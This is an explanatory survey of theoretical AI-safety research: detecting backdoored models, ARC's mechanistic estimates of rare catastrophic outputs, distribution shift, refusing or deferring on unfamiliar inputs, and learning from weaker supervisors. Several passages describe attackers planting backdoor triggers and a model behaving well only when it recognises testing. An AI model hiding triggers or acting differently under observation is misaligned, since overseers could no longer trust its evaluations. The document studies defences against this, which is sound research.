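They describe this as a game. The attacker chooses a function from some class, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and a source of inputs. A random input from that source then becomes the trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer to the trigger while changing its answers to at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

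The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could make the original look like the altered version and vice versa, and no defender could do better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper instead lets the attacker pick the input but not the true pattern of answers.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching each possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

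The defender can win by learning the function again from its own answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker may change one answer in a million. The defender collects about 200,000 of the suspect function's answers to random inputs and uses them to predict its answer to the input being checked. The chance that this sample includes an altered answer is at most 20%. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes the majority prediction. If that prediction differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. With these numbers, the defender wins at least about 98% of the time. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so for them the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

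This strategy can take exponential time, but it is efficient if the class has an efficient learning algorithm, so every class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. The converse is false, at least in a standard theoretical model where every program can consult the same random function. In that model, Christiano and colleagues construct a class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

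With decision trees, a defender can do better by looking at how the model reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, leading to a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose every input is equally likely, the tree has 1,000 leaves, and the attacker changes at most one answer in a trillion. The trigger must then reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the altered one. An ordinary input has at most about a 0.1% chance of going that deep in the original. The defender can therefore count the questions and raise an alarm at 20, which takes no longer than using the tree once.

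For programs in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that when attackers may use any circuit of polynomial size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against all of them. The proof relies on two common cryptographic assumptions. One is that one-way functions exist. The other is that a programmer can scramble programs so that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs that do the same thing. Filters outside the model have a similar limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models have harmful prompts or outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

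Most models that people might want to defend fall between decision trees and arbitrary circuits. Christiano and colleagues single out circuits with few layers relative to their size. Theorists believe no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits from examples, but nobody knows whether an efficient defender could protect them.

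## Whether a network's behaviour can be explained from its weights

An inspector who can't certify that a model will never misbehave might still estimate how often it will. The usual way is to run the model on many inputs and count the failures. This works badly for rare catastrophes, because a model that fails once in a billion inputs will almost certainly pass a million tests. ARC, the nonprofit that Christiano runs, wants to calculate the probability of failure from the model's structure instead.

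The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how developers could use the result. They would build a "catastrophe detector" out of other AIs, then train the model to lower the probability that the detector goes off. Suppose the detector goes off only if three conditions hold, each condition holds for one output in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who could only run the model would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate that probability, but someone who knew the structure could measure the three conditions separately with three million.

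Most research on the inner workings of networks looks for partial explanations that people can understand. ARC wants complete explanations, which could be as long and as hard to read as the network itself. An algorithm would use the explanation to produce the estimate. ARC doesn't think it is safe to assume that people will be able to understand the parts of a network that matter for safety.

### The presumption of independence

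If a, b and c are fair coin tosses, each bracket in the formula (a AND b) OR (a AND c) is true with probability 1/4. Treating the brackets as independent gives the formula a probability of 1 − (3/4 × 3/4) = 7/16 of being true. But both brackets contain a. The formula is true when a is true and at least one of b and c is true, which has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Noticing the shared a corrects the estimate without testing the formula on any inputs.

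Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed making this kind of reasoning precise. They start by treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a formal description of a quantity, along with arguments such as "both brackets contain a", and returns a best guess of its value. A new argument can overturn this guess, unlike the conclusion of a valid proof.

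ARC wants such an estimator to meet several conditions. It should be linear, meaning that the estimate for a sum equals the sum of the estimates. It should also respect proofs, so that an argument proving something about the quantity settles the matter. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that the estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates for some kind of formula would usually be 10% too high, it should already have lowered them. The main open problem in the 2022 paper was whether any estimator can accept the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones.

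ARC also wants its estimators to be "mechanistic", a word it hasn't formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never relies on the assumption that unexamined cases are like examined ones. Winer gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, the usual sampling estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts at zero, because there is no reason to expect more of one score than the other, and counts only the scores of the numbers checked. Its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

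If the scores are as unrelated as coin tosses, the true average will typically be about 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is around a thousand times more accurate than the pollster's. If the scores are related, the mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong until someone supplies an argument that takes the relationship into account. ARC accepts this risk because a model might behave well only when it is being tested, and anyone who extrapolated from that good behaviour, or from samples of the model's internal parts, would be misled.

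### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plan works only if surprising facts about networks have explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have an explanation. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits. The gates in these circuits can all run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs.

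The circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a circuit that behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that has property P is therefore probably special in some way. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

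The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier, V, takes a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions. For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept, but for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does. The advice acts as a short certificate, and ARC hopes it would describe the structure that gives the circuit property P.

If the conjecture required V never to be wrong, it would imply that NP = coNP, meaning that whenever a search problem in NP has no solution, there is a short proof that none exists. Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP. The conjecture therefore allows V to make mistakes, as long as it accepts no more than 1% of random circuits.

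V needs this freedom because a circuit can have property P by chance. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Whether an input breaks P then depends only on those 2n bits. Of their possible settings, 2ⁿ end in n zeros, and each of these has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of still ending in n zeros after the scrambling. On average, one does. The chance that none does, so that the circuit has P, is about 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and since it may be unable to distinguish them from the rest, it will probably accept the rest too.

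ARC rejected a simpler version about circuits that output 1 on every input, because V could have checked this well enough by trying a few random inputs, with no explanation. In the final version, a circuit may have bad inputs too rare to find by sampling. With n = 100, it would take about 2¹⁰⁰ random inputs ending in 100 zeros to find a bad one, even in an ordinary random circuit.

Christiano expects certificates to exist, in line with Gowers's principle. ARC's experiments with small circuits provide a little evidence for this. Neyman reports that when those circuits had property P, the reason was obvious from looking at them. But small circuits have little room for a complicated reason. Aaronson suspects that networks with such a property will usually have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

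Someone could hide the reason by building a circuit with property P and then scrambling it. This wouldn't refute the conjecture, because the advice could contain the original circuit and the steps used to scramble it, and V could repeat those steps. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that for every verifier, some circuits have property P for reasons that no short advice can convey to it. But scrambling does show that such advice may exist and still be infeasible to find.

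ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. It still hopes to find a particular V that seems to work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC says it might stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

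### Which random networks make the question meaningful

In Aaronson's version for neural networks, a network takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers. A verifier has to distinguish two kinds of network. In the first, all the weights are drawn independently from a bell curve. In the second, every input gives at least one positive number. An output with only negative numbers stands for a disaster, so the second kind is safe. If a random network gives unrelated outputs for different inputs, each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of disaster. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so a random network almost certainly has disastrous ones. A certificate would show, with perhaps 99% confidence, that a network is of the safe kind.

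The question is not worth asking if random networks give nearly the same output for every input, since most of them would then be safe simply because that one output happened to contain a positive number. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) showed that whether this happens depends on the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted total. They proved that in very wide random networks, with suitably scaled inputs and weights, different inputs lead to nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero when its input follows a standard bell curve.

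ReLU fails this test because its output is never negative. Its outputs for different inputs therefore share a positive component, which makes them more alike at every layer. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, and it continues towards 1. The average of ReLU over a standard bell curve is

∫₀^∞ z × e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

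so subtracting 0.399 from ReLU makes its average zero. The correlation then falls from 0.5 to about 0.43 and 0.36, and continues towards 0. Aaronson's blog post gives the shift as 1/√π, or about 0.564, but this is a slip that would leave an average of −0.165. The paper has the right constant. Tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, needs no shift because its positive and negative halves cancel.

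The paper's formal statement of the conjecture mistakenly gives the network n input bits instead of 2n. With n bits, a random network would have only one disastrous input on average, and about 37% of random networks would have none. V would have to accept all of these, which contradicts the requirement that it reject 99% of random networks. The 2n-bit version in the blog post avoids this problem.

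Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. Random networks are closer to real AI than reversible circuits are, but they behave less like random functions. The remaining dependence between a reversible circuit's outputs shrinks exponentially as the circuit grows. For random networks, the proof shows only that it shrinks polynomially, and making it exponentially small might require an exponentially wide network.

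### Estimating rare outputs of language models

ARC has also tested estimation on trained models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code or English words, and tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion samples of each kind to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to roughly 65,536 runs, few enough that ordinary sampling would probably miss any given one of these tokens.

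Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for how unlikely those inputs are. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), presumes independence. It takes the model's internal state just before the output for each of 65,536 inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, giving about 4.3 billion artificial states, and counts how many would produce the token.

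The search methods did better than QLD. Wu and Hilton scored estimates with a loss that is 0 for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for one ten times too high and about 6.7 for one ten times too low. On the four-layer model, the two search methods had average losses of 1.48 and 1.92, compared with 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for the best constant guess. QLD remained worse than the search methods even with many more samples, so its main problem was the assumption that the two parts are independent, which can be false even when they are uncorrelated.

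But search can't work if the inputs are too hard to find. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with 256-bit outputs. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output at 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random. Developers would lower a search-based estimate by finding bad inputs and training on them, which they already do. A structural estimate could let them train against failures that nobody has found.

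*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test with a different scoring method. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without this adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no suitable inputs, while QLD usually overestimated the probabilities.

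Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one internal state in ten gets through each of six stages, the event has a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophes may prefer overestimates, but this is only a weak argument for QLD, since anyone can multiply another method's estimates by a safety factor.

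All these experiments concern single tokens, which a company could filter out. The catastrophes that worry ARC would involve long plans and many actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could define such an event, for instance by judging whether a program contains bugs.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a stricter standard for its estimators. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate of its average output with a typical error of ε standard deviations. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in about the same computing time, if it is given an explanation of the network that is roughly no longer than the network itself. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, the estimator has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

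Suppose that, by a simple argument, a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time, but the real figure is 49%. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference is too large to be chance, ARC expects it to have a structural cause. Perhaps some gates share inputs, like the two brackets that share a, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The explanation would then be that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator would check the 1,024 combinations.

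In the second case, an estimator with time for only 512 checks would do just slightly better than sampling, so the principle requires only that an estimator match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, acknowledge that the general conjecture is bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies.

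ARC first found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling for a few mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. The 2026 paper, which the UK's Alignment Project helped fund, extends these methods to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The networks have random weights, and the algorithm uses a given network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs.

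Some averages can be calculated without sampling. For a standard normal input, an integral gives the average output of ReLU as 0.399, while sampling would need about 21,000 draws for a typical error of 1%. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the total roughly follows a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the network's inputs and calculates the averages and correlations of each layer's neurons from those of the layer before. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which describe how groups of neurons depart from a bell curve. Tracking more of them takes longer but gives a more accurate answer if the network is wide enough.

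For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, requires ε to be at most about 1/n, and leaves out constant factors, which get worse with depth.

They then tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of arithmetic, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The comparison doesn't measure running time, which the current program spends mostly on minor steps, though the researchers expect better programming to fix this.

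The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. For networks with four hidden layers, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would usually include no event that rare. The method remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

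These results are the clearest evidence so far that analysing a network's structure can replace sampling, but they apply only to untrained networks. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training changes the weights. They don't know whether mechanistic methods can match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones when the estimate must be extremely precise.

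The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a competition platform, to improve its algorithms for random MLPs. Christiano wrote in *returning to arc* that for the next six months he would focus mainly on finding mechanistic explanations of networks and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

### Whether a record of training would help

For trained networks, ARC plans to watch the training and note each piece of structure as it appears. A finished network might be too scrambled for anyone to work out its structure from the weights, but someone who had followed the training might already know it. ARC conjectures that an algorithm running alongside the training could build the explanation in about the same computing time as the training itself, roughly doubling the total. It considers this a small burden if it avoids a catastrophe.

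Winer acknowledges that this is far off. He writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The estimators also need a description of the inputs that a model will receive, and nobody has a formula for what people ask a chatbot. Winer thinks it is acceptable to learn that description from samples, because nature hasn't been optimised to fool anyone, while a model may have been. ARC has also spent little time defining the good behaviour it would train for.

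Keeping the whole record of training would be cumbersome, so Eric Neyman asked whether a short digest of it would be enough. In Aaronson's formal version, a string x of n² bits stands for the training data and all the random choices made during training. An efficiently computable function f turns x into f(x), an n-bit string that stands for the trained model. Some facts about the model may be determined by f(x) but easy to compute only if x is also known. The question is whether x can always be efficiently compressed into a digest, of length proportional to n, from which those facts are still easy to compute. If n is 1,000, x has a million bits and the digest perhaps a few thousand.

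Aaronson's possible counterexample uses N, the product of two large secret primes. Let f(x) be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, where we choose b so that these remainders take as long as possible to start repeating as x increases. The facts we want are the remainders when cˣ is divided by N, for other numbers c that share no factor with N. They are easy to compute from x, and f(x) determines them, but nobody knows how to compute them efficiently from f(x) alone.

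The remainder of x after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest that is enough, because the powers of every such c, modulo N, repeat after (p − 1)(q − 1) steps. If N is 15, the primes are 3 and 5, and the powers repeat after 2 × 4 = 8 steps. If x is 1,000,003, its remainder after division by 8 is 3. We can therefore compute 7³ = 343 instead of 7 to the power of 1,000,003, since both leave a remainder of 13 after division by 15.

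But computing this digest requires (p − 1)(q − 1), which is as hard to find as the factors of N. Aaronson sees no other way to compress x that would work, though he hasn't proved that none exists. A quantum computer could factor N and compute the digest. The function also looks nothing like the training of a neural network, so even a proven counterexample would rule out only a method that works for every possible training process. ARC could still look for a digest that works for the way developers actually train models.

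## Whether safe behaviour learned in training can be guaranteed in use

ARC's estimators need a description of the inputs a network will receive. Learning theory's guarantee for rules learned from examples is similarly limited, because it covers only new inputs from the same source as those examples.

### What examples guarantee

Suppose a learner searches a finite set H of candidate rules, and at least one of them is right about everything. A rule that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of inputs gets m random examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is below |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance under δ, the learner needs

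m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, any rule that fits them all is then wrong about at most ε of new inputs.

If there are 2¹⁰⁰ rules (about 10³⁰) and ε and δ are both 0.01, the learner needs 100 × (69.3 + 4.6), or about 7,400 examples. The number is this small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. But a network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each is one of 2 to the power of 112 billion possible rules, so the formula requires about 7.8 trillion labelled examples of safe behaviour, which is more than anyone has.

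A change in the inputs is a worse problem, because more examples don't help. Suppose an AI assistant handles payments, and every payment in its training is under $1 million. The rules "always ask permission" and "ask permission for payments under $1 million" both fit all the examples, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

Aaronson argues that alignment can be seen as a problem of predicting how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and would never assist in building biological weapons. It might continue to behave that way, or it might have said so only because it could tell it was being tested. He doesn't see how to distinguish these cases without theorems about what a model does on prompts unlike those in its training. He would like to start by explaining why models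 already handle unfamiliar inputs as often as they do.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

No learner can be guaranteed to be right about every kind of input after seeing only one kind, but it can decline to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software trained before 2019 to spot abnormal lung scans, which might miss the signs of COVID-19. The paper's learner gets labelled examples from the training source and unlabelled inputs from wherever people will use it. It returns a rule and a description of the inputs on which to trust that rule.

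PQ learning, named after the training source P and the source in use, Q, allows a learner to refuse some inputs. With high probability, the learner must rarely answer wrongly on inputs from Q and rarely refuse inputs from P. The definition does not limit refusals in use, because the learner may have to refuse every input if all of them are new.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first finds a rule h that fits the training examples. It then looks for another rule that agrees with h on those examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs, and refuses every input where the two disagree. It repeats this until no such rule is left. At that point h can't be wrong about many of the remaining inputs, because the true rule would then agree with h in training and disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm would have continued. In the payments example, Rejectron would refuse the payments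 over $1 million if the new inputs included enough of them, without having to determine which rule was right.

The unlabelled inputs are essential because, without them, a spammer who finds one image that fools a filter can send it repeatedly, and each copy looks ordinary on its own.

This protection needs a lot of data. With 2¹⁰⁰ rules, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is, can be as high as 100. The published bound then gives no guarantee with 7,400 examples. To keep refusals of familiar inputs under 1% and errors in use under 2%, the bound requires about 160 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. Part of this need for data is unavoidable. For some classes, the number of examples must grow like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε as the error ε shrinks, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples.

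The guarantee also assumes that the right answer to each input stays the same and that some rule in the class always gives it. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule, and finding that rule can be infeasible even for simple classes. With neural networks, a developer could train a second network to agree with the first on old data and disagree on new data, but the theorem wouldn't cover the result, because training may fail to find such a network even when one exists. In a small test, a variant of Rejectron was trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. It was accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

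Refusing can also do harm. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where the training data leaves out a group of people, such as those with dark skin in a collection of faces. Collecting better data is the right remedy there, because the system could otherwise keep refusing to serve that group.

### Testing for a shift

A learner could check new inputs as a batch and refuse the whole batch if they look too different from the training inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) sets two requirements for such a learner, each of which must hold with high probability. If the learner accepts the batch, its rule must be wrong about at most a fraction ε of the new inputs (soundness). If the new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, the learner must accept them (completeness). The definition makes no assumption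 about the new inputs, but it lets the learner reject a batch because of a harmless change.

Detecting every possible change could take a number of samples exponential in the number of features, so the learner checks only for changes that could affect its rule. One method compares the averages of the features in the two sets of inputs, then the averages of products of two features, and so on up to products of k features. If these match, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data. The squared difference between two such polynomials is itself a polynomial, and its average depends only on the averages of products of up to 2k features. If enough of these averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the old inputs must nearly agree on the new ones.

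The method works for decision trees and halfspaces, but only when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. A halfspace adds up weighted features and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. Even with a convenient distribution, testing for a shift can take far more time than learning. For monotone functions, whose answer can only change from no to yes as features are switched on, ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in the square root of the number of features. Klivans and colleagues proved that a learner that also has to test for a shift needs time exponential in the number of features.

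*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether to reject a whole batch and deciding about each input are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor, if the training inputs can follow any distribution. A learner that rejects a batch has detected some difference between old and new inputs, and the paper's method amplifies that faint signal until it can sort individual inputs. Testing for shift is therefore probably infeasible even for halfspaces unless the training data is well behaved, because an efficient method would solve a learning problem that has been open for decades. The difficulty disappears if the learner can get labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the new ones.

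*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, which have smooth S-shaped outputs, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and not too prone to extreme values. For deeper networks with more general neurons, it grows like 2 to the power of k^1.5 × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer, t is the depth and ε is the error. With 100 neurons, two hidden layers (t = 3) and an error of 0.1, the exponent is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound, and a better algorithm may exist, but at present the guarantee is far from covering a language model.

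### Asking for help

An AI reading a lung scan can leave it for a doctor, but an AI driving a car has to act, and its actions change what it encounters next. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an AI that imitates a person and can hand any decision back to them. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the world resets after each attempt, which would undo the damage from a crash.

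The imitator starts with a list of models of how the person might behave, and updates their probabilities whenever the person acts. It considers only the models whose probability is high enough relative to the likelier ones, with the cutoff set by a number α. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. Suppose one model gives a 70% probability that the person would brake and 30% that they would steer, and another gives 50% for each. The imitator brakes with probability 50%, steers with probability 30%, and asks the person the remaining 20% of the time. As it learns, the predictions of the models it considers converge, so it asks less often.

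Cohen and colleagues tested an imitator on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator began with about half a million models of the agent's taste. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps required choosing a restaurant, so it asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

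Cohen and colleagues prove that if α is far below the imitator's initial probability for the true model, that model will almost certainly stay among those the imitator considers. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge is then also unlikely with the imitator in charge. This covers disasters that nobody has thought to describe. However, the true model must be among the imitator's candidates from the start, which they admit is often unrealistic.

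The limit on questions is also very loose. The theorem bounds the sum, over all steps, of the cube of the probability of asking. For the travel agent, that bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could ask at every one of the 32,768 steps without exceeding it. The simulation went far better than the theorem guarantees, which is encouraging for the method, but the theorem doesn't explain that success.

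Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use the list of models. They point out that most learning theory allows any single mistake as long as average performance is good. An AI that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% at each step has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps. They therefore want the total risk of catastrophe, beyond the mentor's own, to shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows, while the AI asks its mentor for help less and less often.

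An AI that rarely asks a mentor for help cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general, since in the worst case it can be almost certain to cause one. A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an ordinary learner could learn step by step, and if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends asking for help to actions that permanently change the AI's situation, and *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an AI that has no mentor and can only decline to act. The assumption about similar situations is hard to accept for language, where changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

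An AI that only imitates can't do much better than the person it copies. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an AI that pursues rewards but is cautious about new plans. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that some actions could bring a huge loss, −L. Suppose L is 1,000 and a familiar plan is worth 0.8. If a new plan would normally earn 1 but the AI sees a 0.1% chance of the loss, the new plan is worth about zero, so the AI keeps to the familiar one. If even its best plan looks worse than −1, a mentor takes over.

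Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this AI eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, and that it won't cause any event a short program could recognise until that event has happened under a mentor's control. The proofs apply to an ideal reasoner that considers every computable world, and no computer can run such a reasoner. A developer could copy the idea in a real system, but would have to test whether the system avoids the right kinds of novelty.

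### Counting mistakes in advance

The class of behaviours in the result by Plaut and colleagues is learnable if it has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case, when an opponent chooses the inputs one at a time and reveals the right answer after each guess. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰ rules, the dimension is at most 100, because the learner can go along with the majority of the rules that have been right so far, and each mistake then eliminates at least half of them.

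Some very simple rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the right answer is yes for every number above some unknown threshold between 0 and 1. The opponent can always name a number between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" so far and declare the learner's guess wrong. If the numbers are drawn at random instead, the same threshold is easy to learn. Guarantees against an opponent are therefore much harder to get than guarantees about typical use.

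*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues that nobody can predict how many mistakes a language model will make on a dangerous request. The paper treats the model as a learner that builds its reply token by token, and counts a mistake each time the model departs from the safest reply it could give. The best achievable limit on the number of mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe replies. Under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can calculate that dimension for every set, even to within a constant factor.

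The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. The majority argument immediately gives an upper limit of 20 mistakes for a set of about a million safe replies, and the hard part is finding how far below 20 the true figure lies. The hardness result also covers only the worst case over all possible sets. More importantly, the dimension describes an ideal learner that finds out the right token after every guess. A chatbot in use gets no such correction, so a company would learn little about its own model even from knowing the dimension exactly.

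Spelda and Stritecky see a benefit in the same result, since attackers can't calculate the dimension either. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works and, as Spelda and Stritecky report, programs can already search for such prompts without calculating any limit on mistakes.

### Why safety may transfer worse than skill

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical reason for doubt. It compares how well two AIs do on new tasks, one that copies a safe teacher and one that copies a teacher who ignores safety. A drone flying to two neighbouring addresses would normally take almost the same route to both. If a forbidden zone is in the way, the safe routes may pass on opposite sides of it, so a small change in the task can require a large change in behaviour.

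Slutzky and colleagues study simple systems whose next state depends linearly on the current state and the controller's action. The safe controller must cope with the worst disturbance within some limit. They prove that, in many cases, the best safe controller changes faster as the task changes than the best ordinary controller does, and that under certain conditions the ratio between the two rates can be arbitrarily large. Functions that change quickly are generally harder to learn from examples, but this is a tendency rather than a theorem about any particular network, so they also ran experiments.

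Slutzky and colleagues trained a neural network to fly a simulated quadcopter and a Llama 3.2 language model to handle customer records. Both models copied a safe teacher and a careless teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they were considerably worse at copying the safe one. A company that judges its AI on the tasks it was trained on may therefore overestimate its safety on other tasks by more than it overestimates its skill. The researchers doubt that more training on a limited set of tasks will be enough to fix this.

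### Learning from a weaker teacher

All these methods assume that the labels are right or that the mentor can be trusted. People supervising a more capable AI will sometimes mislabel its work. OpenAI studied a stand-in for this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, mistakes included. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model taught only by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% when trained on correct labels, a strong model that scores 80% when trained on the weak model's labels has recovered two-thirds of the gap.

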